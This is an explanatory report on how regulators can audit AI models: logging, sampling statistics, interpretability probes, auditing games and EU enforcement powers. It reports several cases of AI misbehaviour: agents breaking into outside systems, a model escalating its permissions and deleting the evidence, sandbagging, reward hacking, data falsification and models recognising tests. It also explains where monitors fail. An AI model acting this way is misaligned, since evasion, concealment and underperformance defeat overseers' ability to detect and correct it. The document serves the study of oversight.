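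This would stop a lender from answering a complaint by handing over a fairer model than the one it used. The lender can also commit to each applicant's data and each decision. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed model, applied to the committed data, produces the committed decision, without revealing any of the three. It can also show that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. This is why Kroll and colleagues think the public doesn't always need to see the code. They acknowledge that the methods can be inefficient for some applications.

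Commitments establish that the company fixed its rule before it knew who the applicants were and applied the same rule to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They don't establish that the rule was lawful. For example, Earnest could have committed to its scorecard, including college default rates, and applied it consistently.

A commitment also doesn't preserve the file. If the lender deletes the old model, the examiner learns only that something is missing. A court can assume that evidence a company destroyed would have hurt its case, but a regulator needs the power to make companies keep the evidence. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites the researcher Alex Engler's finding that many agencies lack the authority to make companies retain data, code, models and technical documents.

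Companies also have to decide what to log, because a program records only the events it is written to record. Anyone with access can rewrite an ordinary log file, and Kroll and colleagues note that companies therefore often send sensitive logs to a separate, restricted computer. For an AI agent that handles insurance claims, a useful log would include the model version, the data the agent read, each action it took, and each time an employee overruled it. It would also include the "seed", a small number from which a program can generate all its random choices, so that an examiner can replay the decision exactly.

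Examiners may not know enough about what might go wrong to choose these items in advance. Full records are therefore safer than summaries. If a company keeps full conversations, and not just a monthly count of complaints, an examiner in 2030 can search them for a kind of deception that nobody had described in 2027. Keeping everything costs money and puts customers' privacy at risk, so a regulator might require full records only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and shorter retention for the rest.

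### When violations are rare

With full records, an examiner may have millions of interactions to choose from. Suppose that a chatbot breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and that she reads a random sample. If she recognises a violation with probability *d*, the chance that she finds at least one in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *d*/10,000)ⁿ.

| Conversations reviewed | She recognises every violation | She recognises half |
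|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and breaks a rule in about 100 of them. One person might take several weeks to read a sample of 3,000 conversations, and she would most likely find no violations. That result would limit how common violations are likely to be. If they occurred in more than about 1 in 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who recognised all of them would have less than a 5% chance of seeing none. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 violations a day.

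The right-hand column assumes that the examiner misses violations at random, as a tired person might. If instead there were two equally common kinds of violation, and she always recognised one but had never heard of the other, her chance of finding something in 3,000 conversations would still be 14%. Reading 60,000 would almost certainly turn up the kind she knows, but she would miss the other kind however many she read. More staff can therefore make up for rare violations or careless reading, but not for examiners' ignorance of a whole kind of violation.

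Automated screening helps in the same way when violations are rare. If software flags half of all violations and 1% of innocent conversations, then out of a million conversations with 100 violations it would flag about 10,050, including 50 violations. Roughly 1 in 200 flagged conversations would be a violation, so an examiner who read 3,000 of them would almost certainly find several, even if she recognised only half of the violations she read. But somebody has to tell the software what to flag. A search for anything unusual needs less guidance, although it will miss a violation that has become routine.

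Discrimination in lending calls for a different calculation because each refusal can look reasonable even when the overall pattern doesn't. A sample of 3,000 files can be enough to reveal that pattern. If a lender approves 60% of 1,500 white applicants and 55% of 1,500 black applicants, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The examiner would still need to find out why the gap exists, but she wouldn't need to find a rare event to know that something needed explaining.

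### Finding violations nobody listed

Supporters of after-the-fact examination reply that examiners don't have to start from a list of known violations. In a thematic review, officials choose a subject, such as how insurers use chatbots to handle claims, and study it at several companies by asking open questions. They might watch the system work, ask staff what has surprised them, and read the cases employees argued about. Comparing companies also gives examiners a baseline. If four insurers' chatbots each pass a tenth of claimants to a human and the fifth passes almost none, the fifth deserves a closer look even though no rule sets the right number.

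Thematic reviews suit the problem best because they teach an agency what to put on its checklists. But they are slow and depend on curious staff, and an official under pressure to close cases will probably prefer a checklist.

Complaints can reveal harms that officials haven't thought of, but job applicants, like people who get high insurance quotes, often can't see how a model has affected them. Complaints may also fail to reach the regulator. Of the comptroller's test calls about New York's hiring law, 75% never reached the department responsible, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received very few complaints, but with calls going astray like this, it can infer almost nothing from the low count about how many employers comply. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, conclude that non-compliance with the law is often discovered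 only through structured reviews.

Whistleblowers have an advantage over every other source because they may know what the company intended. A measurement could show that a Volkswagen polluted more on the road than in the lab, but an employee could say that this was deliberate. But employees can't report a problem that nobody at the company has noticed. If Massachusetts was right that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, its staff had no test results to leak.

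Incident reports can show regulators patterns that no single company would see, but a narrow definition of an incident, like the one in California's law, leaves out unfamiliar cases. Regulators can find leads with less work in other agencies' files. The comptroller's auditors searched federal employment discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using hiring tools. The city could have done the same from its offices.

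These replies are strong when somebody can see the harm, such as a customer, an employee or an outside researcher. They are much weaker when a violation harms many people slightly and the company has no reason to measure it. To find violations of that kind, the examiner depends on full records and on a specialist with time to explore them.

### Whether checks before release have the same problem

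An approval office also needs a definite rule, a sign, a baseline, evidence and skilled staff, and it needs them earlier, when less information is available. Volkswagen's cars had to pass a laboratory test before sale, but the test did not reveal their true emissions because the cars could detect it. Kroll and colleagues give a worse example. Officials who did not know what to look for relied on a manufacturer's claims about its software when they approved a radiation therapy machine for use on patients. A subtle bug let the machine deliver unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. Correction was delayed because, as the later inquiry found, engineers and operators were so confident in the machine that they failed to recognise the problem even after several accidents.

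Testing beforehand is much better than examination afterwards at finding a rare failure, if somebody knows what triggers it. When a condition arises in only one of every 10,000 conversations, a tester can create it in every test conversation. The examiner in the sampling example might need 30,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that a tester could provoke in an afternoon. If nobody suspects the trigger, testing loses this advantage, and one of millions of real customers will probably encounter the failure before a tester does.

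Some precautions also work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. An insurer's AI agent that has no permission to delete records can't erase them, whether it makes a mistake, misunderstands an instruction or follows a hacker's orders. Releasing a system to 1,000 customers before a million limits the damage from any failure that shows up quickly. A regulator can require such limits in advance even if it can't predict the failure. It can also require the logs and commitments that make a later examination possible, which a company can't create after it has made the decisions being examined.

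A check before release must be followed by another to confirm that the company used the system it submitted. Kroll and colleagues note that American election officials have often run updated, uncertified voting software instead of the certified version because they wanted a new feature or a fix. A published commitment to the certified version would let an examiner detect the switch.

The two kinds of check differ most after someone identifies a new kind of violation. An approval office can test the next system for it. An examiner can also search old records for earlier cases, as OpenAI did when it reviewed billions of past runs and found that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. She can then tell the people affected and, if the harm can be compensated, order the company to pay them.

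## What an examiner can learn from a model's internals

Logs can show that an AI agent broke into a website without showing why, or whether the agent would do it again. For a simple model, an examiner can often answer such questions by reading the weights. She can see, for example, that a lender's scorecard takes off 12 points for a high college default rate. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so researchers use indirect methods. Since 2025, several teams have tested these methods on models with deliberately planted faults, which gives some idea of how well the methods work.

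### What there is to inspect

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, and examiners can use both. Outside-the-box access means access to information about how a company built and uses a system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

| What the examiner inspects | Compliance questions it can help answer |
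|---|---|
| Weights | Is the model in use the one the company tested? Would a little more training bring out a dangerous ability? |
| Activations | Does the model carry information about an applicant's race, or about whether it is in a test? |
| Training data | Did the company use data that the law forbids? Does the data leave out some groups of people? |
| Earlier versions of the model | When did a problem begin? Did the company's fix work? |
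| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes on its way to an answer | Did an agent run into a restriction and look for a way around it? |
| Deployment logs | What did the system do to customers, how often, and did anyone step in? |

Most rules for lenders and insurers concern what a company did with people's data and how it treated them. An examiner can usually answer more of those questions from training data and logs than from activations. Activations are most useful when a model's outputs may be misleading, as when a model "sandbags", or does worse on a test than it could. A frontier model that sandbagged on a test of biological knowledge might look safe enough to release.

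### Linear probes

An activation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a model computes at one layer while processing one token. A linear probe checks that list for a single pattern. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how a team of auditors built probes for deception:

1. They told a model to play either an honest or a dishonest character, followed the instruction with a true or false statement, and recorded the activations.
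2. They fitted a set of probe weights that gave the dishonest cases high scores and the honest ones low scores.
3. They scored some ordinary, harmless conversations to find out what a normal score looked like.
4. They scored the model's activations during the tests they were worried about.

If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the activation, the score is

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + … + *b*.

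If an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), and the probe had weights of (0.5, 1, 0.4) and a constant *b* of −0.7, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The examiner then compares this score with the normal range.

If a probe for dishonesty correctly sorts examples it wasn't fitted on, the activations must contain something that differs between the honest and dishonest examples. The difference may be tone rather than dishonesty, because playing a dishonest character could also change a model's tone. The probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. If a probe could predict applicants' race from a credit model's activations, that would be a good reason to investigate, but the model's scores might not depend on that information.

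A probe that finds nothing can also be useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could distinguish liberal from conservative users by the chatbot's activations, that would be better evidence that it treats both groups evenly than a large set of sample conversations. But in practice, an examiner can only report that the classifiers she tried failed.

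### Sparse autoencoders and descriptions in English

To build a probe, an examiner has to know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need this. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features", chosen from a very large set:

*h* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + *f*₃*v*₃ + …

Here *c* is a constant. Each *v* is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers train the network on a huge number of activations to make this total as small as possible:

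(distance between the real and rebuilt activation)² + *k* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part penalises a poor match. The second penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the *f*s end up at zero. A person or, more often nowadays, another AI model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "AI regulation". The examiner can run the suspect model on her own prompts and see which labelled features become active.

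An examiner can prove that a feature was active, but the feature's label is an interpretation, and the feature may also respond to things the label doesn't cover. Even with a perfect label, she would know only that the topic was present, not whether it changed the model's answer.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations directly in English, without labels. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) explains that one model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Auditors commonly use these tools on models before release. In one case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked out how to give itself higher permissions on a computer, then removed the evidence. The tool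 described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

A sentence like that would be useful to a prosecutor, but these tools often make things up. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they make verifiably false claims about the text a model is reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing have since made the claims substantially more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. But they could only check claims against the text, and there is no similar record for checking a description of a model's motive.

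### Changing the model to see what happens

An examiner with full access can also alter a copy of the model. In steering, she takes the average activation when the model answers honestly, subtracts the average when it answers dishonestly, and adds the difference *v* back in while the model runs:

new *h* = *h* + *a* × *v*

The number *a* sets the strength of the steering. If the model's answers change, the examiner has shown that this pattern affects them, which a probe can't do, but the answers come from an altered model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of auditing tools, found that models steered towards honesty in this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, so a confession from a steered model is a poor basis for an accusation.

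Further training is cruder and has worked better. The examiner trains a copy of the model on a few correct answers, or even one, and measures

gain = accuracy afterwards − accuracy before.

One worked answer can't teach a model much chemistry, so if training on one raises the model's chemistry score by 40 points, it must have had most of the ability already. That doesn't prove the model was hiding the ability, because some models that weren't hiding anything also improve once they have seen how to approach the questions. The examiner therefore needs to know how much an ordinary model gains from the same training.

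*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) extends the idea from hidden abilities to hidden behaviour. Light training on a small, fixed set of examples brought out planted behaviours without using any knowledge of what triggered them. This would help examiners, who often don't know what to look for. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other ways of auditing.

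### Auditing games

Researchers test all of these methods by planting a fault in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what the fault is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue "reward hacking" (getting a high score in ways its developers didn't intend) and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, who borrowed two ideas from the experiment. One was to plant a behaviour by training a model on invented documents that describe it. The other was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in case it reveals something there that it conceals in its answers.

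The result was encouraging, but the teams examined only one model, which did have a fault, so the exercise couldn't test for false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set a harder task. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits meant to test for false alarms. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, then 80 more hours in which they could also train the models.

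| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before they could train it | Probability after they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have done better by guessing, though the game's rules probably pushed them towards extreme numbers.

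Yew was a small, ordinary model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had an unpadded copy of the same model as a trusted reference, but they expected Yew to perform better because it looked bigger, and wrongly accused it of sandbagging when it performed weakly. The error came from a bad baseline, and better tools for reading activations might not have prevented it.

Cedar is the best argument for examining a model's internals. Its transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and after the first phase the auditors wrote that it was the only model they would deploy. Yet their deception probes had given Cedar clearly raised scores on many of the tests, which the auditors noticed but didn't trust. The same probes also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and the auditors had no clean way to tell whether a raised score came from deception or from a habit like this.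 Maple's raised scores came from comparing it with too few ordinary conversations, and they disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set.

Further training settled whether Cedar was sandbagging, because training it on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply across several tests. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test where it sandbagged. Later analysis found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Training can therefore reveal that a model was underperforming but mislead examiners about how much. Training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging.

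With only ten models, counting those in a practice round, and one team of auditors, Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates.

#### Do white-box tools beat black-box ones?

AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models had also been trained not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

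Using only ordinary chat, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, and then applied techniques such as writing the start of the suspect model's reply or having it continue a piece of plain text.

White-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models most strongly trained against confessing. Steering the models towards honesty cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, because the agent spent its time following up false confessions.

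Part of the problem was the auditor, an AI agent. On one model, a sparse autoencoder found a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, since the model wrote programs that cheated on their tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On another model, which was biased against AI regulation, features about AI policy helped the agent succeed in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, though it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a better investigator might get more from the same clues.

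AuditBench can't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence on how often they happen. An AI auditor read 50 answers from a model with no planted behaviour and had to say whether the model was hiding something. When the model was asked direct questions, the auditor cleared it only 8% of the time. The auditor usually accused the model of secretly trying to keep users engaged. Under two other prompts, it cleared the model about half the time.

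Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about their own activations. These "oracles" matched or outperformed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI predictor read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change what the model did. None of the three tools improved its predictions.

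The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed a model's behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the cause in 0.6% of cases. An examiner needs that connection to learn why an applicant was refused.

Nearly all of these experiments involved people at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic uses several of the tools itself. These ties are less worrying because the results were unflattering.

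### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024, when outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send them prompts. Like Kroll and colleagues, they argued that testing can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. An auditor with the weights could search for failures more efficiently, study how the model works, and train it further to see what behavior emerges.

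The later experiments support the claim in Casper and colleagues' title. Prompts and transcripts failed badly on Cedar. But the white-box access that helped most was permission to train the model. Methods for reading its internals have been much less reliable than Casper and colleagues hoped, although they said at the time that these methods were imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because queries show how the system would behave in practice. AuditBench gives this view some support. Its best tools did not need access to internals, but they needed more control over the model than an ordinary chat window allows, such as the ability to write the start of the model's reply. A regulator that had to choose should probably ask for full control of the prompt and the right to train a copy of the model before asking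 for help with interpretability.

None of these experiments tested outside-the-box access. The British auditors weren't allowed to know how the models were trained. A real examiner could demand the training records, which might well have exposed Cedar early in the audit.

### Models that recognise a test

Any test is less useful if the model behaves differently outside it. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect laboratory tests, but a language model can recognize a test without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is now common enough that developers report it in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

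OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Astra's written reasoning indicated that it had recognised an evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level, this rose to 50.6%. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

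A model's awareness that it may be in a test can undermine a bad result as easily as a good one. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise, where it sometimes attacked targets on the internet that weren't part of the exercise. The whole thing was a simulation, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. The institute couldn't say how far this influenced Astra's behavior and is running more experiments to find out.

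More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI had Astra take over partway through 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of these runs, far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned being tested. An examiner could run the same kind of replay if the company had kept its logs.

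But leaving those tasks out excludes only the cases where a model states its awareness. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. If this trend continues, examiners will learn less from reasoning traces and will need to rely more on activations.

Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can also mislead. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model made about 30% more of these remarks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and less to any large change in how the model reasons about tests.

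Steering, or altering a model's activations, can help an examiner find out whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested. According to the forum post *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Anthropic's researchers measured a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose to 8% when they subtracted the pattern associated with evaluation awareness from its activations. This account is second-hand. Altering activations could also make a model behave worse for unrelated reasons, so an examiner should repeat the test, subtracting random patterns of the same size, and attribute only the difference between the results to evaluation awareness.

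### When most alarms are false

Suppose, generously, that a probe catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on only 1% of compliant cases. A company runs it on a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 contains a violation.

- Of the 100 violations, the probe catches 95.
- Of the 999,900 innocent conversations, it flags 9,999.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 0.9%, are correct. More than 99 in 100 alarms are false, even though the probe classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly.

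In general, if *r* is the share of cases that are violations, *s* the share of violations the probe catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*rs* ÷ (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Catching more violations hardly helps, because even if the probe caught all 100, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise that share to 8.7%. The examiner's choice of where to use the probe makes the biggest difference.

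| Share of cases that are violations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

An alarm is strong evidence if the examiner runs the probe only on 50 conversations that customers have complained about, and about 1 in 10 complaints is usually justified. A second test helps in the same way. If she runs the 10,094 flagged conversations through another test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently, about 47% of the remaining alarms will be right. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two deception probes trained on similar examples might both react to double negatives.

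The probe is much better at ruling violations out. Of the 989,906 conversations it does not flag, only five contain a violation. But this holds only if it catches 95% of violations of every kind, including any its designers never thought of.

False accusations are just as much of a problem when an examiner judges a whole model. The AI auditor cleared an innocent model only 8% of the time. At that rate, if one model in ten had a hidden goal and the auditor caught every one, only about 11% of its accusations would be right, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from an accusation.

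### What would hold up in an enforcement case

An examiner who accuses a company of breaking the law has to expect its lawyers and engineers to challenge every step of her argument, and some findings would withstand this much better than others.

| Finding | What it can establish | What the company would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, files and staff messages | What the system did and what people at the company knew | The records are incomplete or out of context |
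| A change to one input, repeated many times on the version in use | That this input changes the outcome | The test conditions differed from real use |
| An ability that appears after training on one example | That the model was close to having the ability already | Innocent models improve too |
| An answer from a steered model | That an altered model can give this answer | No customer ever used that model |
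| A probe score, feature label or English description of an activation | That a pattern was present | The pattern has an innocent cause, and the tool is often wrong |

Changing one input is the most useful of the technical methods. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Google's Gemma model described a short piece of code wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The difference is far too large to be luck, and a company that doubted it could repeat the experiment in minutes. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2. An examiner can run the same kind of test on a refused loan application by changing only the college, without access to the model's internals.

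Findings from a model's internals are better used as leads. The probes were right about Cedar, and auditors would have had a respectable case if they had followed up with a training test. A raised probe score could also justify demanding logs or briefly delaying a release for an investigation, since a mistake there would harm the company much less than a wrongful penalty. For a probe to carry more weight, the examiner would have to fix the method and threshold in advance and test them on both models known to be compliant and models known not to be. The company's lawyers would ask how often the probe is wrong, and nobody yet knows the answer for a frontier model.

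A weak finding about a model can still be strong evidence of what its developer knew. Suppose a developer's own tool describes an agent as hiding its actions, an engineer reports this to her managers, and the company then publishes a statement that it has seen no signs of concealment. The tool might be wrong about the agent's motive, but the engineer's report would still prove that the company had seen such a sign. Under a law like California's SB 53, which penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, that could matter more than what the agent was actually doing.

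## How regulators can get access, staff and outside expertise

To train a copy of a model or read an engineer's warning about it, an examiner needs the legal right to request access, a safe way for the company to provide it, and an agency that can find people with the skills to do the work. Regulators often have only one or two of these. The European Union has wide legal powers over frontier models and has just begun to use them. California has passed two laws to organise a profession of AI auditors, but neither requires companies to hire one.

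### Legal powers in the European Union

National authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems, such as hiring software, while only the European Commission enforces those on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission does this through its AI Office, under three articles that each grant more intrusive powers than the last.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
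|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents a provider has to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance | Whenever it can state a legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | When the answers under Article 91 aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk |
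| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |

A systemic risk is a danger that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm in the EU. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before each step, and the Commission can make the provider's promises in the last of these dialogues binding. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request, misleads it or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

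To check ordinary compliance, the Commission has to request documents before it can test the model. This order is reasonable when a document may be missing, because asking takes little effort, but it works less well when the documents may be wrong, since the company wrote them. For systemic risks, the Commission can evaluate the model without requesting documents first, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

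National authorities follow a similar sequence under Article 74. A provider of a high-risk system must give them full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found those tests insufficient. This order is about right for a credit model, because an examiner will usually learn more from the data than from the code.

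Article 74 doesn't mention a model's weights, however. Elsewhere the Act lets a notified body inspect a trained model's parameters as a last resort, so a national authority might have to argue that its general powers let it do the same. Many authorities have more basic problems. Every member state was supposed to name its authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

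### What the Commission has asked so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

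Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the safety questions covered the security of models, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The questions about security included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

Two incidents from the summer explain the interest in escape. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, according to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the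 EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are good questions, but they all belong to the first step, and the companies being investigated supply the answers. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over particular incidents. Uuk also summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to use every step if it needs to. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims such as how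 much computing power a company used or how a model scored on a test.

The Commission may also have to defend its authority to ask. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press say it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks from *developing* a model, as well as from selling or using it, and its exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale. If the Commission loses, the EU will miss risks that arise before release, as would an approval office that looks only at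 public releases.

### How to examine a model without taking it away

A legal right to inspect a model leaves open where the examiner works and what she can take away. Companies have good reason to worry that someone will copy their weights. Casper and colleagues described physical, technical and legal safeguards for white-box access, which in practice amount to a room for the examiner, an interface to the model and a contract.

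The simplest option is a room at the company's office, where the examiner works on a computer with no internet connection. A guard or supervisor checks that she leaves with only her notes. She can read unredacted reports and interview the people who wrote them. But a small agency may have to send its only specialist to San Francisco for a month.

A controlled interface lets an examiner work remotely. The weights stay on the company's computers, and she sends instructions, such as to run 500 prompts and score the activations with a given probe, or to train a copy of the model on a worked answer and report how much it improves. She gets back the results. The company can also limit how much data leaves. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and stealing it through an interface that releases at most one gigabyte a day would take nearly three years. A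 probe score takes up about four bytes, so the examiner could score a million conversations using less than a hundredth of one day's allowance.

An examiner who tests a model through an interface run by the company has to trust that it connects her to the model customers use, unless the company has published a cryptographic commitment to that version that she can check against. The company may also be able to read her tests. If it keeps them, it can train its next model to pass, and the agency will have to write new ones. The agency's agreement with the company should therefore protect the examiner's secrets as well as the company's, and she should save her best private tests for a machine that the company can't monitor.

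Companies are most likely to ask for too much in the contract. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces terms that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 for outside evaluators of frontier developers. An evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. It couldn't copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but it could publish anything else, including complaints about how the company had treated it. It would also have to say whether it thought the company's redactions were appropriate.

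These are fairly generous terms from a company that would be subject to them. But they depend heavily on the word "reasonable", and a regulator should want someone other than the company to decide which answers are reasonable. A regulator also needs to keep evidence, because an official may have to prove a violation in court two years later, whereas an evaluator who writes a public review can leave the files behind. The company could store a sealed copy that neither side can alter.

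Redactions also limit what the public can learn from an evaluator's review. A company may have a good reason to redact a risk report, for example if it describes a technique that makes AI research much faster, since publishing the technique would help other developers speed up too. But when details are redacted, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement and on the company's decision about what to hide.

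A regulator could fill this gap because it can read the unredacted version without publishing it. It could check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions and whether each redaction protects a real secret. With powers like those in Article 91, it could demand that evidence even from a company that would never have invited an outside evaluator.

### Where the skill could come from

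Reading the unredacted version is of little use to an official who can't understand it. Agencies can get the necessary expertise in several ways, and most will need more than one.

| Source of skill | What it is good for | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in the agency | Repeated work on similar systems, and judging what outsiders produce | The agency has too little work to keep specialists busy, or pays too little to keep them |
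| A state institute that serves the whole government | Expensive research and tests of frontier models | It may have no power to make a company act on its results |
| Secondments from companies or universities | Up-to-date knowledge of how developers work | The visitor may go back to an employer the agency regulates |
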